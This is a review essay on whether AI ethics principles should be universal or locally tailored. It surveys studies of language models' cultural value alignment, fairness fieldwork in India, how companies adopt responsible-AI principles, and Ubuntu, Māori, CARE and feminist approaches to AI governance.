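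All five models that Tao and colleagues tested gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were a distance of 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Telling it to answer as someone born and living in Jordan cut the distance from Jordan to 0.36, but telling it to answer as a Finn raised the distance from Finland to 2.43. Overall, naming the country brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries and cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57.

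*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) introduced another early test, GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Durmus and colleagues also asked models how someone from a particular country would answer, and found that the models sometimes justified their answers with stereotypes.

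People often cite these studies as evidence that AI imposes Western values. They are evidence about the models of that time, but much weaker evidence about the standard list of principles, because the map measures attitudes to things like religion, authority and family, not to transparency or accountability. For example, a company could build a model whose views on religion are typical of Jordan and still refuse to explain its decisions to people there.

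### What newer models do

Later models are much better than earlier ones at describing a country named in the prompt. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested how well four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) could describe 40 countries. They asked each model what share of a country's people would choose each answer, so the results could reflect divisions within a country. Their map is similar to the one Tao and colleagues used but has a different scale, on which the average country is 0.40 from the centre.

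The models' average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 when the question named the country, and between 0.49 and 0.62 when it asked only about "a population of adults". Placing every country at the centre of the map would have given an error of about 0.40, so the models' default answers don't describe a neutral world average. Three of the four models, all except Gemini, also placed countries too far towards self-expression values, the direction in which the older GPT models leaned.

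The models were most accurate for Iran and least accurate for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Their answers also tended to be out of date, by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini and 7 for Claude. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured 45% to 68% of the change. Values in six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal properly in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model.

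A company that tried to set context-specific values by asking a model what Thais want, instead of asking Thais, would therefore get a confidently worded answer that was several years out of date or wrong.

The earlier *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models described every country in nearly the same way, close to the middle of most scales. Daryani and colleagues found some of this tendency in Claude and Qwen, but countries mostly differed as much in the models' answers as in the survey. The two studies used different questions, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the models.

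In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) separated a model's knowledge of what a population thinks from its use of that knowledge when someone from there asks a question. They put 101 survey questions to four models for 13 combinations of language and country. In one version, they changed only the language. In others, they said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict what such a person would say.

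An answer's score is its distance from the answers that people in the country gave. Suppose 62% of people answer yes to a question and 38% answer no. An answer of no is then 0.62 away, and an answer of yes is 0.38 away. If the model answers no by default in English and yes once it is told the country, it has improved by 0.24. The table gives the average improvement, from starting distances between 0.31 and 0.37.

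| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language changed the models' answers, as in the depression case, but usually not for the better. Gemini's answers moved slightly closer to local people's, and the other models' moved a little further away. Telling the model where the user was from, which is closest to how people use a chatbot, helped only a little or not at all. Asking the model to predict local people's answers worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of mentioning a country had about the same effect. Even with prediction, GPT-5.4 closed only about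 a fifth of the gap between its answers and local people's. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because these models gave a single answer, which can't match the range of answers in a divided country.

The models improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and did worse on democracy and trust in institutions. Those last two subjects are probably more relevant to responsible AI, since people who distrust their institutions may want different safeguards.

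Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether closer alignment is always good, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. A model that matches a country's average view of women's roles could give a young woman there the same advice she is trying to escape. The model may also fail to match the average view. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented the health attitudes of internet users, and of people with more education and income, better than those of others. An answer meant to reflect Kenyan views may therefore be closer to the views of a graduate in Nairobi than to those of a herder in Turkana.

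### Whether the scores are stable

All these studies assume that a model has cultural leanings that a questionnaire can measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five models from 2024 and early 2025. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the answers ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. Reversing the list of options could therefore shift a model's answers by more than typical countries differ from each other.

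The researchers also had models judge versions of job applicants' cover letters that sounded, for instance, more individualist or more collectivist. Requiring the models to give reasons first changed their preferences. Some preferences also changed when the prompt called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

Khan and colleagues also tested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The model ranked countries when it was forced to choose, but when a neutral option was added, it chose that every time. This makes the original ranking look much less like a settled preference, though it doesn't rule out bias, since a neutral option also allows a safe answer.

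Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer like people from particular countries. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the gap between countries. With a prompt optimised by software, it was 1.94 times. Some of this gap may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which tend to fall nearer the middle of a scale. Daryani and colleagues, who asked newer models for percentages and averaged ten attempts, got much closer matches.

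In *GYROval*, Didenko and colleagues gave their scenarios to twenty models, varying the topic and the role the model had to play. They also tested eleven of the models in Russian and with a different randomness setting. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. These results suggest that researchers may be able to say one model leans more secular than another, but should report a figure such as "60% secular" only alongside the questions that produced it. Only three of the 14 earlier tests that Didenko and colleagues reviewed came with any reliability statistics.

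Even if a model's questionnaire answers were perfectly stable, they might not predict its behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite one project in which models' questionnaire answers had almost no correlation with what the same models wrote about concrete situations. In another, the correlation between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task was below 0.3. A developer who adjusts a model until its survey answers resemble those of Jordanians may therefore change very little for its users in Jordan.

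Instability in a model's answers weakens the claim that the model reflects the values of Finland or the United States, and equally weakens a company's claim to have made it culturally neutral. The broader finding that older models leaned towards Western answers is more secure, because Tao and colleagues found it across five models and many wordings.

### Asking the public and local testers

Developers can also ask people to choose the values before training a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers trained a model on the rules with broad support. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, and the public emphasised objectivity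 and accessibility more. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's.

The experiment shows that a company can let outsiders write some of the rules without making the model worse, but not what people in Kenya or Peru would have written. The researchers still had to decide whom to invite, how much support a rule needed and how to merge similar suggestions. The benchmark covered stereotypes relevant to English speakers in the United States, which suited an American public. A Kenyan version of the experiment would need Kenyan participants and a benchmark designed for Kenya.

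Local people can help write the tests too. In late 2024, a Singapore government agency and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked people from nine Asian countries to try to get biased answers out of four AI models, in English and in their own languages. This lets people look for prejudices they know, which a translated American test would miss.

The drawback is that the results are hard to compare. If testers in Thailand and South Korea look for different stereotypes, a higher count in one country may mean that the model is worse there or that the testers were better at finding faults. Fort and colleagues had similar difficulties when they tried to make their sentence pairs comparable across seven contexts. A company that wants a single ranking needs the same test items everywhere, but the more it standardises them, the more likely it is to test chatbots for prejudices from cultures other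 than their users' own.

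## What fieldwork shows when standard principles reach organisations and communities

A company could add caste to its bias test and still treat people in India unfairly, because even a good test relies on the assumptions that the data cover the people the system will affect, that each record belongs to one person, and that someone will respond when a user complains. To check such assumptions, researchers have interviewed people who build AI systems and people who work with the communities those systems affect.

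### Fairness methods in India

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* that standard fairness methods fit India badly. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 36 computer scientists, activists, lawyers and other experts, most of them in India. They also studied news reports, policy documents and AI systems in use there. The interviewees had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. They could describe problems that outsiders would miss, but they were speaking for other people, and their accounts can't show how common each problem is.

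About half of Indians had no internet access at the time. Most of those without access were women, people in rural areas or Adivasis (South Asia's Indigenous peoples), so data from phones and websites left them out. The data could also carry the prejudices of people who were online. Many interviewees worried about apps that map unsafe areas and produce safety scores for the police. They said the users were mainly middle class and tended to mark areas that were home to Muslims, slum dwellers or Dalits (the people the caste system ranks lowest). More police might then patrol those areas, and an auditor who checked the scores against users' reports would find nothing wrong.

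Records may also describe someone other than the person they name. Women often borrow phones, and male heads of household sometimes answer surveys for them. Popular lending apps judged people partly by their phone habits, counting daily calls to parents, more than 58 stored contacts and playing car-racing games as signs of good credit. One interviewee had found that women took out loans in male relatives' names, to avoid what they saw as bias, and then repaid the loans. The lender's records would credit the men for those repayments.

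Caste is hard to test for, even when researchers know it matters. Surnames often reveal caste, but researchers have no large public collection of Indian names like the one in the US census. An American postcode can hint at a person's race because of past segregation, whereas many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. The same clue can also mean different things in different parts of India. Owning a motorbike means little in Mumbai but may mark someone as the richest person in a village.

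These problems make fairness harder to measure, but India's "reservations" involve a different idea of what fairness requires. Under this system, which is part of the constitution, marginalised groups get a fixed share of places. Equal opportunity, a common American measure of fairness, instead requires that qualified people have the same chance whichever group they belong to. Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations as a possible model for fair algorithms.

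Suppose a college has 100 places and 400 qualified applicants, of whom 360 come from privileged castes and 40 are Dalits. Under equal opportunity, each has a 25% chance and 10 Dalits get in. If the college reserves 30 places for Dalits, a qualified Dalit's chance rises to 75%, and that of a qualified applicant from a privileged caste falls to about 19%. An auditor who tested for equal opportunity would fail the college for following a policy that India's constitution supports. Americans have also argued about quotas, and the US Supreme Court has banned various kinds, so the disagreement is not only between India and the West.

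Interviewees complained that people had almost no way to get mistakes put right. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash, then drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it. Another pointed out that if a central computer stops someone's welfare payments, the person may not know why or whom to ask. Local officials used to sort out such problems, but automated systems often bypassed those officials. In the United States, by contrast, journalists, researchers and campaigners had enough access to data and officials to help bring about bans and pauses on face recognition.

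Most of these complaints support the standard principles. The blind passenger needed accountability, and the welfare claimant needed transparency too. Interviewees also described Dalit street cleaners whose employers made them wear trackers with cameras and microphones. Some of the women among them avoided the toilet because they feared the camera. An ordinary privacy rule, properly enforced, would have protected them. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting a model's fairness to India can be "window dressing" if nothing else changes.

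The interviews also raise a problem for context-specific values. Many interviewees described India's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes, and one asked, "fairness for who?" If a foreign company hired such a team to write Indian principles, the principles might reflect the values of the people at the top of the caste system. Sambasivan and colleagues want marginalised communities to help define the problems and say what they expect from fairness. They also hope for general approaches that respond to local needs, a position close to ethical pluralism.

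### Who chooses the values inside a company

For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 engineers, designers, managers and policy staff at 10 organisations about how they put responsible AI into practice. All but one worked for an American organisation, although five of them were based in the Global South, so the study mainly covers American companies and their overseas staff.

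In some companies, managers chose the values and everyone else carried them out. One engineer said that by the time a project arrived, "the ethics of it was cleared". In other companies, employees, whom a programme manager called "responsible innovation vigilantes", raised concerns themselves. They could pick values that suited their product, which is what supporters of context-specific values want. But they did this on top of their own jobs, often without recognition, and two practitioners said that doing both had pushed them to give up the ethics work.

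Teams also favoured values they already knew how to handle. Eighteen of the 23 were comfortable discussing privacy and security, which had established rules and dedicated departments. They found explainability and robustness less familiar, and three said that teams put off values without a benchmark. Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* and similarly found that some ethics work gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. A value such as reciprocity or respect for elders usually has no department or metric, so a team with a deadline would probably leave it until last.

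Colleagues can disagree about whether their organisation should have common values at all. A senior data scientist at a non-profit said that about half the team believed in one set of values for every product, while the other half strongly opposed this and thought values depended on the project. Someone who asked for "the organisation's values" would therefore have to take sides in that disagreement.

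Even when a team agrees, its client may not. One team was building a system to manage street lights and wanted to prioritise high-crime areas, because a blackout there could be dangerous. The client replied that vandals would keep breaking the lamps there and create a backlog of repairs. The request stayed on a waiting list until the team stopped pursuing it. Both sides had reasons based on local conditions, but the people who lived on those streets seem to have had no say.

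Users may also object to treating values as negotiable. Four practitioners reported that teams thought they could introduce a value in stages, while users expected it from the start. One of them, an analyst at a financial firm, said that users see these values as rights that others have ignored. If a bank ranks privacy fourth because that suits its business, its customers may still think they are entitled to it.

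### Engineers who think it is someone else's job

Many engineers never reach the point of choosing between values. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and others with AI expertise at companies and universities and on open-source projects. The participants, 26 of them men, came from North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They often acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were beyond their power, ability or responsibility to answer.

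Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand all of it. A power station's security camera might combine a method from an academic paper, a model from an open-source library, and further training by the firm that installs it. At each stage, people can reasonably think that someone else knows more about the consequences.

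An academic who had developed a general method for improving models saw no particular risk in it, because it could do nothing that other machine learning couldn't. Another participant compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which someone else then turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demos from existing parts knew that translations could be biased, but expected the client to deal with the bias. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual reality software for the defence industry was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

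Standard guidelines fit this arrangement badly because they call for engineers to predict harms in places they know nothing about. Context-specific values don't solve the problem either. A hospital in Accra may know exactly what its patients mean by privacy, but if it buys a model from abroad, it can't change the training data, and the developer who can may never have heard of the hospital. Widder and Nafus therefore suggest building on relationships between the people along the chain, so that each can act on what they know.

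### How much variation a multinational should allow

The wider dispute also arises within multinational companies, because head office writes principles for people in many countries and lines of business. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) studied a company with more than 50 business units, in industries including retail and hospitality. From June 2024, the researchers, who worked at Stanford and the luxury goods group LVMH, interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents, but they didn't examine code or test any systems.

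The head office had issued a charter that included explainability, fairness and privacy. It formally applied to every unit, but each unit had to work out how to comply, and the head office was still developing a way to check. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. Staff had tools for measuring fairness but didn't always know which measure suited their system. Units in different countries had different expectations about consent and didn't always adjust their systems consistently. If something went wrong, the unit might deal with it without telling anyone.

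Jafari Meimandi and colleagues point out that existing frameworks rarely address how much variation is acceptable. They propose three layers: a minimum standard for the whole company, a central team that offers tools and advice, and local teams that apply the principles and report problems. The minimum would include documenting models, recording where data came from, and identifying high-risk systems. This makes clear what offices must document, but not how far they may differ in applying the principles. If the Paris office thinks fairness forbids using customers' nationality to recommend products and the Dubai office disagrees, both could document their systems fully, and the head office would still have to decide whether to allow the difference.

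Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend putting visibility ahead of control, so that a company at least knows where its units use AI and how they assess it. That knowledge is useful in itself, but they base their framework on interviews and documents and haven't measured whether it reduces harm.

### The case for principles of an organisation's own

People who want companies to write their own principles argue that staff may take more responsibility for rules they helped to write. The rules can also fit the company's existing procedures, so a hospital could add questions about AI to its safety reviews. They add that a company that knows its own work can say in advance which value comes first when two conflict, which a general list rarely does. Jakesch and colleagues' survey gives some support to this last point, because the ranking of values changed from one setting to another.

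*Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (Benjamins, 2020) offers an early method for choosing AI principles. Benjamins, who worked at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, suggests that an organisation first set aside matters for governments, such as autonomous weapons and the future of work. It should then concentrate on unintended consequences, such as bias, since it can control the intended ones. Next, it should decide whether its principles will cover every aspect of an AI system, including ordinary security, or only problems specific to AI, such as explainability. The emphasis also depends on the organisation's sector, so an airline might stress safety, while an insurer might stress fairness and explainability.

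At Telefónica, several departments drew up the principles together. The company offered employees a course on them and provided software tools, for example to check data for bias. Anyone who designed, developed or bought an AI system had to answer questions about each principle. If the answers raised a concern, a "Responsible AI Champion" discussed it with the team, and unresolved cases went to a group of experts and then to the company's responsible business office.

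Telefónica's principles are mostly the standard ones. They call for AI to be fair, transparent and explainable, and human-centred, with privacy and security. The company adapted the training, the questions and the chain of decisions, which suggests that an organisation can make principles its own and fit them to its circumstances without inventing new values. A common list may even make this easier, because it gives staff a draft to start from.

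Auditors can also check an organisation's work against its own principles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors compare a system with the company's declared principles before release, since more formal and universal standards don't yet exist. A company that has promised to avoid unfair bias then has to show its auditors what it did to avoid it, though this works only if the promise is specific enough for them to tell whether the company kept it.

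Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, interviewed 30 employees of five British technology businesses in 2021 and 2022 to find out whether company values influence how people behave. The interviews were about values in general rather than AI principles. The researchers distinguish values a company advertises from values people act on, and conclude that the second kind can encourage moral conduct. Employees thought good examples and sincere belief mattered. But the study relied on employees' own accounts, at companies that had agreed to take part, and didn't check how anyone behaved, so it shows only how values might work in a willing company.

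Using AI may also change the values that an organisation wants it to follow. In the opinion article *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Bate and Lloyd (2026) complain that most references to responsible AI treat values as fixed rules that people can write down once and enforce forever. They argue that generative AI changes the organisation itself. Suppose a charity prides itself on personal replies, and its staff start using a chatbot to draft them. The replies arrive faster, managers begin to praise speed, and after a year few people remember why anyone spent an hour on a letter. An auditor who then asked whether the chatbot fits the charity's values might be told that it does, because those values had changed.

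If they are right, an organisation that wants its own principles has to keep revisiting them and comparing what it does now with what it used to care about. A fixed outside standard has an advantage here because a company's daily habits can't change it.

### A company can choose values that suit it

The obvious objection is that a company will pick principles it already meets, which Floridi warned about as ethics shopping. Under Benjamins's method, this could happen without any dishonesty. If the principles cover only unintended consequences, a firm could deliberately build software to spy on workers, check it carefully for bias and pass, without ever being required to ask whether it should build the software.

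A company's real values may be the problem. Maile and colleagues recall that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, accused the company in 2021 of persistently putting profit ahead of ethics, in a culture of moving fast and breaking things. On her account, the problem was that employees followed the company's values.

Some staff worry that companies use responsible AI principles as advertising. The research director of a large technology company told Varanasi and Goyal that he supported work on explainable AI but feared that companies wanted it mainly to persuade people to buy their software. Two others had similar worries about privacy and trust.

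Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, think such suspicions are sometimes justified but prefer a more charitable view, that companies contain groups with competing aims, so their principles can come from real concern, commercial interest and a wish to look good all at once. They also blame the gap between principles and practice on confusion about who is responsible, poor communication between engineers and social scientists, and too many tools that few people have tested. None of these problems depends on whether the principles came from the OECD or from the company's own staff.

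Mittelstadt gives both sides reasons for doubt. He argues that people who turn a broad principle into a more specific rule must justify the rule separately. Wide agreement on fairness doesn't justify a particular limit on error rates, for example, because someone could accept the principle and reject the limit. This supports the case for local decisions, since people have to take account of the technology, the setting and local norms. But he also notes that a developer can sign up to a vague code without giving anything up, and that doing so can improve its reputation. A company that writes its own code has even more freedom to keep it vague.

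He wants ethics to cover businesses as well as individual engineers, so that people can question whether an application should exist. He also calls for case studies of working systems, for independent audits, and for governments to consider licensing the developers of high-risk AI, as they license other professionals. Local staff would still help work out what a principle requires, but others would also judge whether they had met it.

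### Whether a code changes decisions

The best-known experiment on codes of ethics in software found no detectable effect on ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer.

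The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that it rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. In one, a developer could download company data to a personal drive to work at home. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to do so, as did six of the 56 who didn't. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any situation, for students or professionals.

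The experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a situation about the duty to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code and 59% of the others chose the same option. With about 50 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap that size. The control group had also heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement. Mittelstadt goes too far in citing the experiment as evidence that the code has little effect on day-to-day decisions, because the participants made imaginary decisions about an imaginary company.

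Evidence from other fields is mixed. Several of the earlier experiments that McNamara and colleagues cite found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect. Mittelstadt cites an analysis combining many studies, which found that codes had a discernible effect on behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. This supports Maile and colleagues' emphasis on values people act on. But it doesn't show that the values have to be the organisation's own, since a company could enforce the OECD's principles just as firmly.

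McNamara and colleagues also found that knowing about a past scandal may influence decisions. Nineteen students recognised a situation based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. None of them said they would write such software, while students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to. The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, so students who followed the news may have been more careful anyway. Still, the result suggests that a company might do better to teach its staff about past disasters than to give them a list of principles.

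None of these studies compares the outcomes of tailored and standard principles. A fair test might take 40 similar clinics that use the same software to decide which patients to see first. Half, chosen at random, would follow the OECD's principles, and the other half would write their own with patients and staff. A year later, researchers would compare how many urgent cases each group had missed, how quickly it had corrected mistakes, and whether patients thought it had treated them fairly. The choice of measures could decide the result. Scoring every clinic against the OECD's headings would favour the clinics that used them, and the scores would mean little if each clinic judged itself. Patients from both groups would therefore need to agree on the measures before the trial began.

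## Principles written from other starting points

Several groups have written their own AI principles. African philosophers started from Ubuntu, while Māori and other Indigenous peoples started from authority over their data. Feminist organisations started from unequal power between women and men, and the South Korean government started from human dignity and the common good. The standard list probably leaves something out if these groups chose different values, but if they chose much the same ones, their complaint may be more about which values come first and who decides what those values mean.

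### Ubuntu

In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi argues that when AI harms people, especially through automated decisions, it violates the relationships that are central to personhood in Ubuntu. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that Mhlambi bases personhood on how people treat one another and rejects the belief that it comes from reasoning. A longer summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that people can lose and regain this kind of personhood, depending on what they do for social progress, social harmony and human dignity.

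Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, turn Ubuntu into four principles for developers: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity". They object that the European Commission's guidelines treat trust as something engineers can build into a system and auditors can check. They see trust as a relationship between people. They also replace respect for autonomy with respect for persons, which takes account of people's ties to others and protects everyone's dignity, regardless of how well they can reason.

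These two versions of Ubuntu may conflict. If personhood depends on how people treat their community, someone who refuses to share data that would help their neighbours might lose standing. Amugongo and colleagues seem to rule that out, because they think dignity belongs to everyone. A developer who wanted to apply Ubuntu would first have to choose one of the two versions.

Ubuntu could change how a hospital buys a diagnostic system that nobody can fully explain. Amugongo and colleagues draw on Cornelius Ewuoso, who argues that such systems leave gaps in what doctors and patients can tell each other, in who takes responsibility, and in how patients make informed decisions. A technical explanation helps but isn't enough, so the hospital would also involve the community throughout, and record whom it consulted and how their values shaped the system. This takes time, and in a Berkman Klein Center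 *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi accepted that a process that seeks consensus is "always going to be slow".

Most of this adds to the standard principles, but on privacy some versions of Ubuntu contradict them. An abstract for the Africa Knows conference describes Ubuntu as favouring openness towards members of one's group over individual privacy. Suppose 30 neighbours save money together through an app, and one of them misses three payments. An ordinary privacy rule might hide the missed payments from the others. On this reading of Ubuntu, the others should know, because their money is at risk. But a rule favouring openness could also expose a woman who is secretly putting money aside to leave a violent husband.

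Some African scholars have noticed this kind of problem. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can marginalise women and that Ubuntu needs to change. The post also criticises many writers on AI for praising Ubuntu's care and solidarity without showing how it would alter a decision. It makes an exception for work on privacy and consent, where some writers treat data as a resource that a community governs together.

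Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, is more sceptical. He thinks Ubuntu is too vague to guide a developer, and he doubts that it is well established even in southern Africa. South Africa's interim constitution after apartheid referred to Ubuntu, but the present one doesn't. South Africa also led work on an AI blueprint for the continent that contains no trace of Ubuntu. Yilma read the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the only five he found in English, and saw an echo of Ubuntu only in Benin's, which lists people, the planet, prosperity, peace and solidarity alongside the usual principles.

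Even Benin's echo of Ubuntu is doubtful, because people, planet, prosperity and peace are also four of the five headings in the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which the drafters may have had in mind instead. Yilma otherwise finds only brief or indirect references to Ubuntu in texts from UNESCO, the African Union and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, so policymakers have mentioned Ubuntu more than they have used it.

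Ubuntu could still guide AI. "Fairness" is vague too, and engineers can work with it only because researchers spent years turning it into measures and software. Amugongo and colleagues have begun similar work by fitting their principles to the steps of ordinary software development. The strategies are also weak evidence of what Africans value, because ministries in charge of digital affairs led most of the drafting, as Yilma points out.

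### Te Hiku Media and Māori data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, puts into practice principles that draw on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, the idea that people look after something on behalf of others, including later generations. Te Mana Raraunga, a network that promotes Māori data sovereignty, has also built its principles on Māori concepts, including *rangatiratanga* (authority) and *whakapapa* (genealogy and relationships). *Whakapapa* implies that data about one person also concern that person's relatives, ancestors and descendants.

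In 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech, enough to start building speech recognition software for the language. Te Hiku then had to decide who else could use the recordings, a real counterpart to the imagined case of the 3,000 speakers and their council.

Te Hiku wrote a data licence based on guardianship, which gives outsiders access only if they respect Māori values, keep within what the speakers agreed to, and pass benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku feared that large foreign companies would gain most from open data because they had the engineers and computers to exploit it. Māori might then have to buy back services in their own language. Many software developers would have published the data for anyone to use, and the standard list gives them little reason not to if every speaker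 consents.

Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition tools, which shows that a small organisation can make useful AI without giving up control of its data. But its circumstances were unusually favourable, because it was a trusted broadcaster with decades of recordings and its own technical staff. Another community might share Te Hiku's values but lack the resources to build its own tools.

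### CARE and Indigenous protocols

Te Hiku's approach is an example of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and culture. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Policy*, Walter, Kukutai and colleagues place this claim in a longer history of governments using data about Indigenous peoples to make policies for them, while giving them little say over how the data is collected or used.

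The best-known principles for Indigenous data are CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019 to complement FAIR, a set of principles for making data easier to share by keeping it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds principles about who gains from sharing and who may refuse.

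This matters most when data aren't personal. A conservation group might want to train a model to predict where rare plants grow, using years of observations by Indigenous rangers. The records contain no names, so an ordinary privacy principle hardly applies to them. But they may reveal where a medicinal plant grows or how to reach a sacred place. Under CARE, the rangers' people would decide whether the group could use the records, and could ask for a share in the benefits or leave some sites out.

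The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, applies similar ideas to the whole design of AI. It grew out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019 with participants from several Indigenous communities, mostly in Australia, New Zealand, North America and the Pacific. Its guidelines begin with locality, meaning that developers should design a system with a particular community and make sure it helps care for that community. They also include reciprocity, and responsibility towards the land and other beings.

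A "protocol" here is a set of rules for proper conduct, which may come with a technology from the start. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, gives the example of Baiame's Ngunnhu, stone fish traps on the Barwon River in Australia. The traps hold fish alive in small ponds and can feed a large gathering. Aboriginal lore governs how people use them and what they owe to one another and to the river. Ruster contrasts this approach with that of modern engineers, who tend to build first and consider responsibility later.

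More recently, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park, in an article for the magazine *UN Chronicle* (UN, 2026), want institutions to ask who defines the categories in a dataset, who interprets the results and who has the power to say no. They want Indigenous people to sit on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, because consultation alone doesn't give them the power to decide. They also argue that some kinds of knowledge should never be digitised. A company that follows the standard list usually asks how to use data responsibly, and may never consider whether to use it at all.

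Eco-Business' *AI should draw on Indigenous values to tackle environmental challenges* describes a recent study's framework for bringing Indigenous values into AI governance and examines how to turn those values into requirements for individual projects. That would help the conservation group, which needs to know whom to ask and when.

Some projects already work in this way, at least in part. Miole and Park mention First Languages AI Reality, a First Nations-led project at the Canadian institute Mila that builds voice AI around data sovereignty. They also cite Mozilla's Common Voice, which speakers of Taiwan's Indigenous languages have helped to build. But Mozilla has traditionally released Common Voice recordings for anyone to use for any purpose. Although volunteers choose whether to take part, under those terms their community can't control how the recordings are used, which is what Te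 Hiku wanted to avoid.

### The feminist principles of July 2026

The Gender in Digital Coalition, a network that includes civil society groups and international organisations, formed in 2023, according to CADE's *Gender in Digital Coalition publishes principles for inclusive AI governance*. In July 2026 the coalition published *Feminist Guiding Principles and Commitments for Global AI Governance*, in time for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It starts from human rights law and feminist political economy, the study of how economies distribute power and work between women and men.

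One of its members, the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi), had set out the shared priorities a few weeks earlier in *Centering gender equality in AI* (2026). They include assessing a system's effects on women before and after release, setting enforceable standards, and considering a pause on high-risk systems that lack safeguards. In a written submission to the UN dialogue, the Gender in Digital Coalition also drew attention to the women who label data, moderate content and assemble electronics, often in insecure jobs. A company's finished product can satisfy every item on the standard list even if the workers who helped make it were treated badly.

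An assessment of this kind could affect a welfare agency's plan to send decisions by text message. The software might be accurate, secure and clearly explained. But where women borrow phones from relatives, as Sambasivan and colleagues found in India, a husband could read or delete his wife's messages. The agency would have to find this out before the launch and offer another way to reach her. An ordinary fairness review, done carefully, might also catch the problem, but a required question about gender makes it harder to miss.

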